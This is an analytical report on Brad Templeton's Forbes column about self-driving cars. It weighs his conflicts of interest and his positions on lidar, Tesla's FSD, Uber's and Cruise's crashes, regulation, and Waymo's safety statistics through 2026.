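# Brad Templeton's Forbes column on self-driving cars

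## The author, the column and the terms it uses

Brad Templeton is a software entrepreneur who has written a column on self-driving cars at Forbes.com since February 2019. The column follows the companies trying to build cars that need no driver, chiefly Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company; Cruise, for years a subsidiary of General Motors; Amazon's Zoox; and Baidu, the Chinese search company. Templeton worked on Google's car in its early years and owns a Tesla. His opinions about both companies are strong enough that readers have asked him whether he hates Tesla.

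### From software to robocars

Templeton came to cars from computing. In 1979 he helped port VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, to the Commodore PET, according to Jalopnik's *Respected Automated Driving Expert Gives Tesla FSD Beta An "F"*. He later founded ClariNet, which delivered an electronic newspaper to subscribers' computers. In *Brad Templeton*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) calls ClariNet the first internet-based business. EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties online, is not a neutral source on this, since Templeton sat on its board for two decades and is now its Chairman Emeritus. He became its chair in early 2000 and served ten years, according to his *Announcement by Brad Templeton*. That background may have contributed to the column's wariness of regulators.

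Templeton has been involved with automated vehicles since 2007, and according to Jalopnik he joined Google's team in 2010. He says he stopped working there in 2013, while EFF says he spent two years on the team. Either way, he was there early in the project, well before it carried paying passengers.

By then he had made the general case for the technology on a website of essays. In *Where Robot Cars (Robocars) Can Really Take Us*, Templeton estimates that robocars could save 33,000 lives and 50 billion hours a year in the United States alone, and he argues for light safety regulation. "Robocar" is his preferred word for a car that can drive itself without full-time human supervision.

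Templeton took several of the column's later positions in a blog post he wrote while Google's car was still a research prototype. The journalist Lee Gomes had argued in *Slate* that the car depended too much on costly maps and could not cope with snow, unmapped traffic signals and much else. Templeton replied in *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?* that cars able to drive almost everywhere would not arrive that decade, but that less capable ones probably would, and would be useful sooner than Gomes expected. He wrote that the first unsupervised vehicles would drive only in limited areas. He also argued that detailed maps were worth their cost because many cars would share them, and that the cars should be judged on whether they crash less often than people do, since no car would be perfect. His forecast about limited areas has held up well, as Waymo opened its service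 city by city. Templeton has used the same argument against Tesla, which set out to drive on any road without a detailed map.

### How the column works

Forbes invited Templeton to contribute, and he accepted to see whether it would extend his reach. In *New Forbes.com post*, Templeton (2019) announced his first column, on what riding in a robocar would be like. He expected a plain interior and passengers staring at their phones. The first reader comment on the announcement is dated 6 February 2019, so the column began early that month or just before.

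A Forbes contributor is an outside writer, not a member of the newsroom. Adrian Hon, one of the first people to comment, said that consultants and executives often used Forbes.com to find business or polish a personal brand, and that he had come to discount links to the site for that reason. Templeton replied that he had seen it work for some people and would give it a try. Hon's concern applies to Templeton to some extent, since he offers keynote talks on self-driving in *Speaking on Robocars* and lists his Forbes articles among his credentials, along with a readership that he says includes the top executives of all the major self-driving companies. *Brad Templeton*, a profile by the speakers' agency Oration Speakers, calls him a "senior contributor" at Forbes.

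Templeton announces each column on his personal blog, *brad's blog*. In the early years, a notice was a few sentences in his own words and a link to Forbes. Beneath a recent notice, he promises the full text free after five days, with no limit on the number of stories a visitor may read. Some recent notices also include a summary labeled as generated by a language model. These summaries are a fair guide to a column's argument, but not to Templeton's wording.

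The column covers more than self-driving cars. In its first three months, its subjects included a desert road trip in an electric car, the design choices facing builders of "flying cars", a television set, and a service that rented first-run films to the very rich for $1,500 to $3,000 each (Templeton, 2019). In 2021 and 2022 Templeton wrote about airline change fees, the Volocopter passenger drone and the etiquette of unplugging somebody else's car from a charger. Later columns covered an electric camping trailer and solar-powered charging for robotaxis. This report covers only self-driving cars, where the column has its longest run of judgements that can be checked. The columns on that subject include news round-ups, test drives, an interview with the head of the supplier Mobileye, post-mortems of crashes and of companies, and a year-end review.

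### The terms

Much of the column's argument depends on who is watching the car and from where. Companies use words like "driverless" loosely, so the definitions matter.

Lidar is a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. If a pulse bounces off a parked truck and returns 200 billionths of a second after it was sent, it has travelled about 60 metres out and back, so the truck is 30 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a three-dimensional picture. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* contrasts a Waymo car, which carries lidar, radar and cameras, with a Tesla, which relies on eight cameras and has to estimate the truck's size and position from their images. The column's main technical dispute in its first years was whether cameras are enough.

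A safety driver is an employee in the car who watches it drive and intervenes when needed. The job is dull, so safety drivers can stop paying attention. In 2021, a video appeared to show one working for the Chinese company WeRide asleep in a car on a San Jose highway. Teams usually begin with two people in the car so that one can make sure the other stays alert. The safety driver does not have to sit behind the wheel. When Tesla opened its robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, it put the employee in the right-hand seat, where they had an emergency stop button and could grab the wheel as a driving instructor would.

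Under remote supervision, an employee outside the car watches that one car continuously and can stop or steer it. Late in 2025, Tesla had a couple of cars in Austin driving with nobody on board. In *Robocars 2025 In Review*, Templeton (2025) presumed that each had a remote safety driver with a wheel and pedals, though Tesla had not said so. He based this on his view that every project watches its cars remotely when it first takes the employee out.

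In remote assistance, the car does all the driving, and a person elsewhere answers its queries when its software is uncertain, without watching it all the time. For example, if sun glare prevents a car's camera from confirming that a traffic light is green, the car stops, and a remote worker looks at the pictures and tells it to go. Years before the column, Templeton described this kind of help as "not live steering, but strategic guidance". Remote assistance can still fail, as in 2021, when remote staff made matters worse by giving the wrong instructions to a Waymo car that could not interpret a construction zone.

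A remote supervisor is supposed to catch mistakes that the car's software has not detected. With remote assistance, the software alerts a person only when it detects a problem, so the car gets no help with mistakes the software misses. A company can therefore move from supervision to assistance only when it trusts the software to detect situations it can't handle.

"Unsupervised" means driving with nobody watching full time, either in the car or remotely. A Waymo taking a passenger across Phoenix is unsupervised even though Waymo's staff will respond if the car signals for help. An empty driver's seat doesn't prove that a car is unsupervised. In 2021 Baidu called its new service in Beijing fully driverless while an employee sat in the passenger seat with instructions to do nothing.

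Full Self-Driving, or FSD, is Tesla's name for its driving software. In customers' cars, a driver must supervise it, so an owner using FSD is in effect an unpaid safety driver. An at-fault crash is one that the self-driving car caused, rather than another road user. Classifying crashes this way takes some care. In 2021 a Waymo vehicle and a scooter collided in San Francisco, but a person was driving the Waymo, so the collision is not evidence about the software. Later that year Templeton wrote about three at-fault accidents and blamed one entirely on the safety driver.

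### What counts as a real robotaxi

A robotaxi is a robocar that carries members of the public between places they choose, for a fare. In his review of 2025, Templeton set out three requirements that distinguish a real robotaxi service from a demonstration. Nobody may supervise the car full time, either in the car or remotely. The service must carry members of the public. Riders must be able to choose both where they start and where they finish, although a short walk at either end is acceptable. He calls a service with full-time supervision "a test project or prototype".

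Zoox was running in two cities by the end of 2025, but Templeton's descriptions suggest that it failed the test in both. In Las Vegas, its vehicles shuttled between five fixed stops, so riders could not choose their own destinations. In San Francisco, it offered point-to-point trips in a few neighbourhoods, but only to an approved group of riders. Tesla's pilots failed because they had safety drivers on board. Waymo passed, with public, unsupervised service in ten cities by his count.

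Templeton applied much the same test to other companies long before Tesla had a service. When Baidu opened in Beijing in 2021 with an idle employee on board, he treated it as a step towards a true robotaxi service and contrasted it with AutoX, another Chinese company, which had gone further. This record counts against the possible objection that a former member of Google's team designed the test to favour Waymo, which passes it, over Tesla, which fails it. The test also follows from the purpose of the business, since a taxi company that pays one person to watch each car saves nothing on drivers.

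The three conditions do not include payment, though Templeton thinks it matters. When California gave Cruise a permit in 2021 to test empty cars without charging for rides, he complained that the ban on fares ruled out a lot of useful research.

Outsiders can check only part of the test. Anybody can try to book a ride and see whether the app accepts the destination, and a passenger can see whether anyone is in the front seats. But passengers can't see whether someone in an office is watching the video feed, ready to brake. If the company won't say, observers have to infer it from indirect signs. Most of the argument about Tesla's robotaxi, including Templeton's comparison of its progress with a student driver's, depends on that inference.

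### Interests a reader should know about

Templeton has been fairly open about his connections. He discloses them most fully in the questions and answers that accompanied his January 2022 test drive of FSD, when he gave the software an F. In *I get and review Tesla FSD*, he says that he has friends at Waymo and many other companies, owns shares in both Google and Tesla, and drives a Tesla of his own and would love the company to succeed. He argues that he has no financial incentive, because he left Google in 2013 and nothing he writes would move either share price. That is a good answer to the charge of talking up a stock but a weaker one to the charge of bias, since a shareholder can sincerely come to believe whatever would benefit their investment. Owning both stocks reduces this concern, but he does not say how much he has of each.

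The Google connection could bias him towards Waymo, though perhaps less because of money than because of his training. He learned the field on a team that built its car around lidar and detailed maps, and people tend to keep trusting the methods they were trained in. His advisory work also has ties to these technologies. Foresight Institute's *Brad Templeton* lists him as an adviser to Quanergy, a lidar company. The Org's *Brad Templeton*, a directory entry, puts that role in the past and includes DeepMap, a mapping company, among his advisory and investment roles. Lidar and maps are the two things he most often faults Tesla for doing without. He also says he advised the chief executives of Cruise and Zoox on founding their companies, which might make him gentler with either.

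It is harder to establish how consistently he discloses these ties. In a notice about the failure of Starsky Robotics, a self-driving truck company, he says that he had advised it. In a June 2021 notice, he reports Nvidia's purchase of DeepMap among the week's news without mentioning a connection, though the notice is only a few lines long.

Templeton bought a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, a few months before April 2019. This might bias him in Tesla's favor, since owners often defend what they have paid for. But owners can also resent a promised feature that does not arrive, and Tesla has sold FSD for years on such promises. His early columns are not consistently hostile to Tesla. In April 2019 he called its plan to run robotaxis with cars returned from leases "brilliant".

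EVANNEX's *Robotaxi Rivals*, a blog post by a retailer of Tesla accessories, reports that Templeton once spent an hour trying to persuade Musk to pursue robotaxis. The post retells one of Templeton's Forbes columns and is not always careful. It puts the employee in Tesla's Austin cars behind the wheel, while Templeton puts them in the right-hand seat. But it also quotes him disclaiming credit for Tesla's change of course while adding that "I do know all sides fairly well", which would make little sense if he and Musk had never had such a conversation. The meeting probably happened, though its date and what Musk made of it remain unclear. It could affect Templeton's judgement either way, since he has some reason to want a project he urged on Tesla to succeed, but also to be annoyed if Tesla does it differently from how he would have.

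His enthusiasm for the whole field may matter more than any tie to one company. He has argued on utilitarian grounds for developing robocars aggressively, because human drivers go on killing people at the present rate during every year of delay. Someone with that view will tend to forgive individual crashes and see regulators as a source of delay, whichever company is involved. In early 2022, a few weeks after giving Tesla's FSD a failing grade, he attacked the federal safety agency for making Tesla stop its cars rolling through empty intersections. He thought this probably set a terrible precedent "no matter how bad Tesla is".

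## 2018 to 2022: lidar, staged demonstrations and the first driverless rides

### Lidar or cameras

At Tesla's Autonomy Day presentation in April 2019, Elon Musk attacked lidar more forcefully than before and gave his reasons. Templeton responded in a column early the next month. *Elon Musk's war on LIDAR* (2019), the notice for that column, describes two philosophies. Tesla believed that a self-driving car needs superb computer vision whatever else it carries, and that lidar adds nothing once the car has it. Most other teams believed they could get a robocar on the road sooner by combining merely good vision with lidar's reliable distance measurements. Both sides could accept that cameras might be enough one day, but they disagreed about which route was faster.

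Templeton sided with the majority. He gave many of his reasons in the comments under the notice, where a reader signing as FKA defended Tesla for ten days. His main reason was reliability. Engineers judge a detector by its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, and its recall, the share of real obstacles it finds. A car will brake for nothing if its precision is poor and hit things if its recall is poor. Templeton agreed that a neural network could learn to estimate distance from pictures, but he doubted that anyone could yet get both figures close enough to perfect for lives to depend on them. Lidar software may not identify an object, but it will detect that something large is in the car's path.

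He applied this to Joshua Brown and Walter Huang, who died in Teslas running Autopilot in 2016 and 2018, and wrote that both would be alive if their cars had carried lidar. Huang's car hit a crash barrier where a carpool exit leaves the highway. FKA thought that a map with the right number of lanes would have fixed the problem for far less money. Templeton replied that Tesla already had lane counts but lacked maps of exactly where the lanes and barriers were. He is probably right about the barrier, which lidar detects easily, but the car would also have needed software that acted on the signal. Uber's test car had lidar and still killed a pedestrian in 2018.

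FKA's better argument was about money. Another reader had written that even a $5,000 lidar costs a robotaxi only a penny a mile. That assumes 500,000 miles of use, which is optimistic because a taxi driven 60,000 miles a year would have to last more than eight years. If the taxi is retired at 250,000 miles, the lidar costs two cents a mile. Either figure is small compared with the $1-a-mile fares Musk was talking about.

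A private car driven 12,000 miles a year for twelve years covers 144,000 miles, so the same $5,000 lidar costs about 3.5 cents a mile. The owner pays the whole amount at the start, which may be harder to accept than paying by the mile, and earns no fares. In 2019 the car would also still have needed a driver. FKA estimated that lidar would cost Tesla $2 billion, which matches $5,000 for each of the roughly 400,000 Autopilot cars Templeton mentioned. Templeton answered that many companies were preparing lidars for well under $1,000, with a goal of under $100 once they made millions of units. At $1,000, the private owner's cost falls to 0.7 cents a mile. Cost was therefore a good reason for Tesla to leave lidar out of the cars it was selling in 2019, but a weak reason for a taxi company, and it became a weaker reason for everyone as prices fell.

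Musk also called lidar a crutch, meaning that a team that relies on it will neglect vision. A reader, Mårten Thornberg, suggested the opposite, that accurate lidar distances are useful for training a camera system. Templeton said that comma.ai, a driver-assistance startup, had done this, and he presumed that many teams had, though not Tesla. Another reader posted a 2016 report of a Tesla test car carrying a lidar, so Templeton may have been wrong about Tesla.

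Tesla later dropped radar as well. In December 2022, a filing suggested that Tesla might bring radar back in a high-resolution form. Templeton thought this would be a good idea and noted that such a radar is a bit like the lidar Tesla had rejected. But Tesla was still relying on cameras alone in August 2026, when Waymo published ten lessons from more than 200 million fully autonomous miles. As Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, one lesson is that cameras alone can't deliver safe autonomy at full scale. In another, Waymo calls it a "false summit" to keep improving a driver-assistance system in the hope that it will eventually need no driver. Waymo argues that driving with a human ready to take over can't teach a system what it learns by driving without one.

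Templeton had described the same split in January 2022. He wrote that most teams were in the "ladder to the moon" camp, which thought a company should work only on full autonomy, starting with a useful set of streets. In the camp's analogy, improving driver assistance is like climbing a ladder to reach the moon, which brings you closer but won't get you there. A smaller camp, including Tesla and the supplier Mobileye, thought they could reach full autonomy by starting with driver assistance and improving it.

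Waymo competes with Tesla, so its service is stronger evidence than the lessons it has drawn. At the end of 2025, Waymo was already carrying the public unsupervised, while Tesla was not. That answers the question Templeton put to his readers in 2019 about who would do this first. This is weaker evidence about lidar itself, because Waymo also had detailed maps, limited service areas and a head start of several years, and nobody has run a comparison in which only the sensor changed.

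### Uber's crash and the person watching the car

The column did not exist when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, so Templeton first wrote about the crash elsewhere. In *Uber robocar hits and kills pedestrian in Arizona*, he relied on early police accounts and speculated that Herzberg was homeless and that Uber might therefore escape liability. One reader called this "pretty disgusting". He did better a week later in an essay that appeared on Robohub as *Almost every thing that went wrong in the Uber fatality* (2018). He argued that a test program must expect pedestrians to cross in the wrong place, cars to fail to detect them and safety drivers to look away, even though all three should be prevented.

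The argument multiplies two probabilities, because a crash becomes possible when the car makes a mistake while the driver isn't looking. Uber's car reportedly needed an intervention every 13 miles. A driver who looks away 1% of the time would miss one of those about every 1,300 miles. If the car needed help only every 10,000 miles, the same driver would miss one every million miles. But Templeton pointed out that drivers get more careless as the car gets better. He suggested having the car fake errors, by drifting out of its lane when it is safe, and scoring the driver on catching them. He also wanted a simple braking system independent of the main software.

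The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious crashes in the United States, presented its findings in November 2019. Templeton's column *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality*, which he reposted in full on his blog, began by correcting his earlier report that Uber's software could not recognize pedestrians outside crosswalks. The software had never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, probably because she was walking a bicycle. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, cyclist and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it never determined that she was crossing the road.

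The safety driver had been streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the drive, including five of the last six seconds. At that rate, a car that needs help every 13 miles would fail to get it about once every 38 miles. Uber recorded video of its safety drivers but had never reviewed hers.

Templeton agreed with the NTSB that the driver was primarily to blame. He wrote that every team's test cars have flaws that would cause a crash if the driver were negligent, and that blaming those flaws would mean blaming this way of testing altogether. A reader accused him of protecting "brazenly unsafe testing". The accusation is unfair, since the column called Uber's software poor, but the NTSB's findings partly support the reader. The NTSB faulted Uber for switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it, and for removing the second safety driver.

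In 2018 Templeton thought a car needing frequent interventions should in most cases have two safety drivers. By late 2019 he thought one was probably enough if a camera tracked the driver's gaze, and he cited the record of Tesla owners, who usually supervise Autopilot alone. He still found Uber's decision to use only one baffling, since Uber had 254 operators for 40 cars in Tempe.

This is why the sleeping WeRide driver of October 2021 bothered Templeton. A working gaze monitor should have woken the driver, or at least alerted somebody. In *Robocars*, a page of notices, Templeton (2021) asked whether some companies were still not monitoring their drivers three years after Herzberg's death. He asked WeRide and said he got only part of the answer.

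In 2019 Robbie Miller, who had blown the whistle on bad practices at Uber, accused the whole industry of "safety theater" and of driving too many unsafe miles. In a notice listed with *Podcast featuring the future of cities*, Templeton accepted some of the accusations but argued that teams have to take some risk.

### Staged demonstrations and the 3.5-mile test

In October 2021 Templeton called most self-driving demonstrations theatre, because a company can film many drives and publish the best one. He later remarked that a video Tesla released in 2016 had looked fine. He proposed that a team drive a random route at a random time announced in advance, and stream the drive live. The team could not rehearse a random route, and the announcement and live stream would stop it from quietly discarding a bad drive.

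Broadcasting a ride would expose bad cars better than it would identify good ones. Uber's 2018 car needed an intervention every 13 miles, so it would have had about a one-in-ten chance of completing a 30-mile broadcast without help. But a car that needs intervention every 1,000 miles, which is far too often for a robotaxi, would succeed about 97% of the time. To show that its car was better than that, a team would have to stream thousands of miles or publish its statistics. Templeton's December 2021 column on the milestones of a robotaxi business instead judged teams by the real bets they make, since they won't let outsiders inspect their technology.

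Tesla did let outsiders choose the route, and Templeton gave it and Waymo credit for that. In January 2022 he turned on FSD near Apple's headquarters, drove a 3.5-mile loop and gave the software an F. Templeton compared the ride to a driving test in which the learner makes three wrong turns, runs two red lights and swerves at two obstacles. (He had failed his own first test, at 16, for getting stuck in a crosswalk.)

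A 3.5-mile drive can be enough to justify a failing grade. By Templeton's figures, human drivers have a minor collision about every 100,000 miles, so a car as good as a person would have about a 1 in 29,000 chance of one on his loop. People take wrong turns and run red lights more often than they hit things, but a car anywhere near ready would still be very unlikely to make several serious errors in so short a drive. The test doesn't show how often FSD failed in general, because he used one car and one version of the software on streets he picked. His estimate that FSD could go no more than a few dozen miles on challenging roads was a judgement from wider experience.

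The next version, 10.9, handled some of the same spots better. Templeton suspected that Tesla had seen his video and fixed the car's behavior at the places it showed, though he had no confirmation. If so, the improvement would be little evidence of better driving on other streets. At the spot where the car had earlier veered left and run the light, it still swerved into the turn lane on two of three passes before correcting itself. In February he reported intervening three times at a single intersection to prevent a crash.

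Readers objected that FSD was a beta that only volunteers could use. Templeton replied that it was really a prototype, and that he graded it because Tesla kept promising a finished product very soon. Others said Tesla deserved credit for trying to drive everywhere without detailed maps, but he gave no credit for ambition. He argued that a car that can drive without a map can also make one, so refusing to use maps only throws away what has already been recorded about the road. He added that even if mapping a mile of road costs $1,000, the cost is spread over the thousands of people who drive that mile every day. This slightly understates the cost per trip, since only the mapping company's own cars share it. If those cars pass 100 times a day, the map still costs only about 2.7 cents a pass in its first year.

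A reader named Stan objected that progress in AI tends to come unexpectedly and that nobody could know Tesla's odds of succeeding. Templeton partly agreed. He called Tesla's plan a long-shot bet on a breakthrough but said it might work, and he did not want regulators to stop it as long as FSD wasn't hurting people at a higher rate than ordinary driving.

### Crashes, and a recall over rolling stops

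That tolerance also shaped his December 2021 column on three at-fault crashes in a short period. Templeton expected more crashes as the cars drove more miles, and wanted people to learn to distinguish a serious error, which shows that a team has deployed too early, from the occasional accident that any imperfect driver will have. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a single crash, because it usually requires a crash rate, and most companies were not publishing the data needed to calculate one.

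He was less patient with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. In early 2022 the agency pressed Tesla to remove an FSD option that let cars roll through stop signs. The resulting recall covered 53,822 cars. According to Consumer Reports, the feature worked only at speeds up to 5.6 mph, in clear visibility, on roads with limits below 30 mph, and when the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles.

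The first of Templeton's two objections in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022) was that a rolling stop is safe. He argued that many countries with better safety records than the United States use yield signs and roundabouts where Americans use stop signs, and that a car traveling at 5.6 mph can stop in 1.1 feet. That distance is about right for hard braking on a dry road, but it leaves out the time the car takes to react, and at that speed a car covers about four feet in half a second.

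His second objection was that NHTSA was claiming a new power. The agency had traditionally decided whether a car was safe to sell, and had never banned a cruise control that a driver can set to 100 mph. One reader cited the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who thought it wrong for software to break the law on a driver's behalf when the driver had not understood what the setting did. Templeton conceded that many users hadn't known what it did, but said FSD did far more dangerous things by accident.

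That reply points to a use for the power he disliked. A year later NHTSA pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 cars, all with the FSD beta. The faults listed in Fortune (2023) included incomplete stops but also driving straight on from turn-only lanes, and were closer to the errors that had earned FSD its F. In 2025 NHTSA was still investigating how FSD behaved at intersections, along with reports that it had entered opposing lanes. Several incidents had happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where the agency understood that Tesla had since acted on the problem. That fits Templeton's suspicion that Tesla fixes particular places after complaints. The precedent he feared did take hold, but so far it seems more useful than harmful.

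### Cruise takes out the driver

Cruise first sent a car through San Francisco with nobody inside late on 1 November 2021, according to Crowe (2021) in *Watch Cruise co-founder hail first driverless robotaxi in SF*. Cruise co-founder Kyle Vogt became the first passenger. Templeton (2021), in *Cruise goes under the hood and talks about their technology*, treated the ride as a big milestone and noted that GM employees were now using the cars as taxis at night.

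A reader complained that Templeton was harder on Cruise than on Waymo and said he should disclose his holdings. Templeton said that his Alphabet shares were less than 2% of his net worth and that he had never held Waymo options. He also asked Cruise to match Waymo's disclosure of every real and simulated contact in about six million miles of driving. That request would favor whichever company had the better record, so it doesn't show much bias.

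Cruise's videos of its rides showed the cars stopping in the traffic lane to pick up and drop off passengers. Templeton, in *Pick-up and Drop-off are big challenges for robotaxis*, observed that many Uber drivers do the same, though it isn't technically legal. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) objected to the stops and opposed Cruise's application for a permit to carry the public. Insurance Journal's *Agency in California Opposes Cruise Robotaxi Application, Citing Safety* (2021) reports that the agency counted 14 stops in the videos and found that none complied with the law. According to the SFMTA filing, the cars stopped in the lane even when kerb space set aside for loading was free.

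The free kerb space weakens the comparison with Uber drivers, who often stop in the lane because they can't find anywhere else. But the dispute fits a question Templeton had raised that July, whether good road citizenship might be harder for robocars than safety. Stopping in the lane may be safe, but it can still hold up other traffic, such as buses.

The objections did not slow Cruise much. In February 2022 it opened a sign-up page for free public rides, with only a handful of cars (Fortune, 2022). In June California's regulators voted unanimously to let it charge for driverless rides, a first in the state (Liedtke, 2022, *GM's Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco*). Templeton had said he was skeptical of Cruise's plans for a 2023 release.

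### Selling rides or selling cars

GM's head, Mary Barra, had already dismissed Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, in December 2021. Templeton (2021), in *GM CEO Mary Barra fires Cruise CEO over robotaxi/car sales battle*, attributed this mainly to Ammann's wish to run a robotaxi business when GM wanted technology for the cars it sells, but allowed for other differences. Benzinga's *Cruise CEO Dan Ammann Fired By GM's Mary Barra*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, gives much the same account and adds a disagreement over selling shares in Cruise to the public.

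Templeton favored taxis, mostly because they are an easier problem. A taxi company can choose the streets it serves and add cities one at a time, while a car buyer expects the car to work everywhere. Taxis can also spread the cost of lidar over more miles. One reader wrote that manufacturers get $350 of the roughly $600 a month that a household spends on a car, and could get all $600 by selling rides. Most of the extra $250 would not be profit, because a taxi operator also has to pay for insurance, maintenance and fuel.

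Mercedes took a middle course. In December 2021 it won approval in Germany for a system that drives in traffic jams, and Templeton wondered what Tesla could have offered its owners if it had not fixated on full self-driving. GM eventually took Barra's approach. Fortune (2024) reported that GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after Cruise's serious crash in 2023, and said it would develop self-driving for personal vehicles. Waymo built its taxi business first, then announced in 2025 that it would work with Toyota on private robocars. Templeton would have recommended that order, though neither company had yet shown that private robocars would sell.

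Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems then owned by Intel, pursued both robotaxis and self-driving private cars. In September 2021 it announced plans for robotaxi services in Munich and Tel Aviv by 2022. In January 2022 Templeton interviewed its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and called Mobileye one of the few companies with a chance in both markets, because it had equipment in over 100 million cars by his count, was building maps from the data those cars collected, and was developing its own lidars and imaging radars. It had nearly everything he faulted Tesla for lacking. A year later he still considered it a company to watch.

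By December 2025 Templeton was less enthusiastic about Mobileye. The European services MOIA and Verne both planned to start in 2026 using its technology, and he called their predictions dubious because Mobileye had not yet shown that it could run a robotaxi unsupervised. He had judged Mobileye by its components in 2022, but now he applied the standard he had set for everyone else in his column on milestones, which was what a company had actually done. His doubt about Mobileye was reasonable, but it misled him about Verne. By September 2026 Verne was using software from Pony.ai to give driverless rides in Zagreb, as Popa (2026) reports in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*.

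## 2023 to 2026: Cruise closes while Waymo and Chinese services grow

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but hit her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph. Cruise's first tweets about the crash did not mention the dragging, according to Understanding AI's *California suspension is an existential threat to Cruise*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, said the footage Cruise showed officials the next day also left out the dragging.

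The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The agency can do this immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Cruise never restarted its driverless taxi service, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024. A human driver had started the crash, so Cruise might have survived the collision itself. But regulators rely on the companies for most of what they know about these cars, so the missing footage gave the DMV a reason to doubt whatever else Cruise told it.

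No post by Templeton about the crash has turned up. Seven weeks before it, a reader of his blog complained of a double standard: promoters boasted of the cars' safety but excused them for not following emergency workers' instructions. Templeton replied that there was a double standard and that there should be, as there is for student drivers. He argued that small early fleets need leeway to make mistakes, because that is how companies find and correct them, but that such mistakes "would not be tolerated in mature systems". He didn't say when a system becomes mature, which by 2026 had become a pressing question about Waymo.

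### The count at the end of 2025

In his review of 2025, Templeton reported that Waymo was giving 450,000 rides a week and had given 20 million in total, over 127 million fully autonomous miles. At that pace, it would match that total in 44 weeks. Templeton thought only Baidu, which reported 250,000 paid rides a week, could claim to be close to Waymo. Two smaller Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, were carrying passengers in China and running test deployments in the United Arab Emirates. Zoox had missed a launch promised for 2024. It had only a shuttle in Las Vegas, with five stops and a sixth planned, and a service for invited riders in San Francisco.

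Templeton's claim that Waymo had public, unsupervised service in ten cities looks wrong. In late November 2025, CBS News listed five: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix. Templeton's list, about a month later, also included Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. At least four of those seem to have opened to riders only in 2026. He was probably counting cities where Waymo's cars were already driving empty or carrying employees, which doesn't qualify as a robotaxi service under his own test.

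The mistake doesn't change the ranking, since Waymo was far ahead in the United States whether it operated in five cities or ten. About half of its business was in California, where it gave more than a million rides a month, according to CBS News. The state's regulators therefore had a good deal of power over the company.

### Five cats against 150

In October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a nine-year-old neighborhood cat that had crawled under the car before it pulled away. The death drew more attention than any other robotaxi mistake that year. Templeton used it to argue that "the statistics are what matter, not the specific incidents". He wrote that Waymo had reportedly hit about five cats in 127 million miles, while human drivers would have killed more than 150 over the same distance.

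He gave no source for either number, and the Waymo figure can include only reported cat strikes. But even if nine in ten of Waymo's strikes went unreported, the true number would be 50, a third of the human total.

The same reasoning explains why a fleet can improve while its reputation gets worse. If Waymo triples its miles and halves its mistakes per mile, the public sees 50% more mistakes. Something like this may have happened in 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) quotes Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp as saying that the rate of edge cases (rare situations that the software may handle badly) was falling as the company expanded.

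Waymo publishes a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports the company's estimates through the end of 2025 that its cars have 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, 83% fewer that trigger an airbag and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. The newsletter also reviewed the 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. This review is a useful check on the estimates, although it relies on Waymo's own crash reports.

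These numbers are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the US, so human drivers would account for only two or three deaths over 200 million miles, too few for a useful comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, treats the whole question as open, which seems too strong for injuries. The comparison also leaves out freeways. In a January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, Waymo described its human benchmarks as applying to surface streets.

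Who caused a crash is also disputed. In 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* quotes Templeton's judgement that Waymo was "apparently not at fault". Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who had objected to Tesla's rolling stops, argues in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that any company that leaves out crashes it did not mostly cause is playing games with the statistics on net harm. He has a point, because a car that brakes oddly can make other people's mistakes more likely. But Waymo's main figure, 82%, covers the crashes its cars get into regardless of who caused them, so his objection does little to weaken it.

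Koopman objects more broadly that crash rates leave out much of the harm. He lists robotaxis that block fire trucks, honk at each other in parking lots at night, fail to stop for pedestrians in crosswalks and drive past stopped school buses. Few of these incidents end in a crash, so a company could have an excellent crash rate and still make a city worse to live in. Koopman predicted, in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, that society would compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, though he conceded that this might not be the best method on utilitarian grounds. Templeton's argument is utilitarian, so the two men disagree partly about values and partly about what the public will tolerate.

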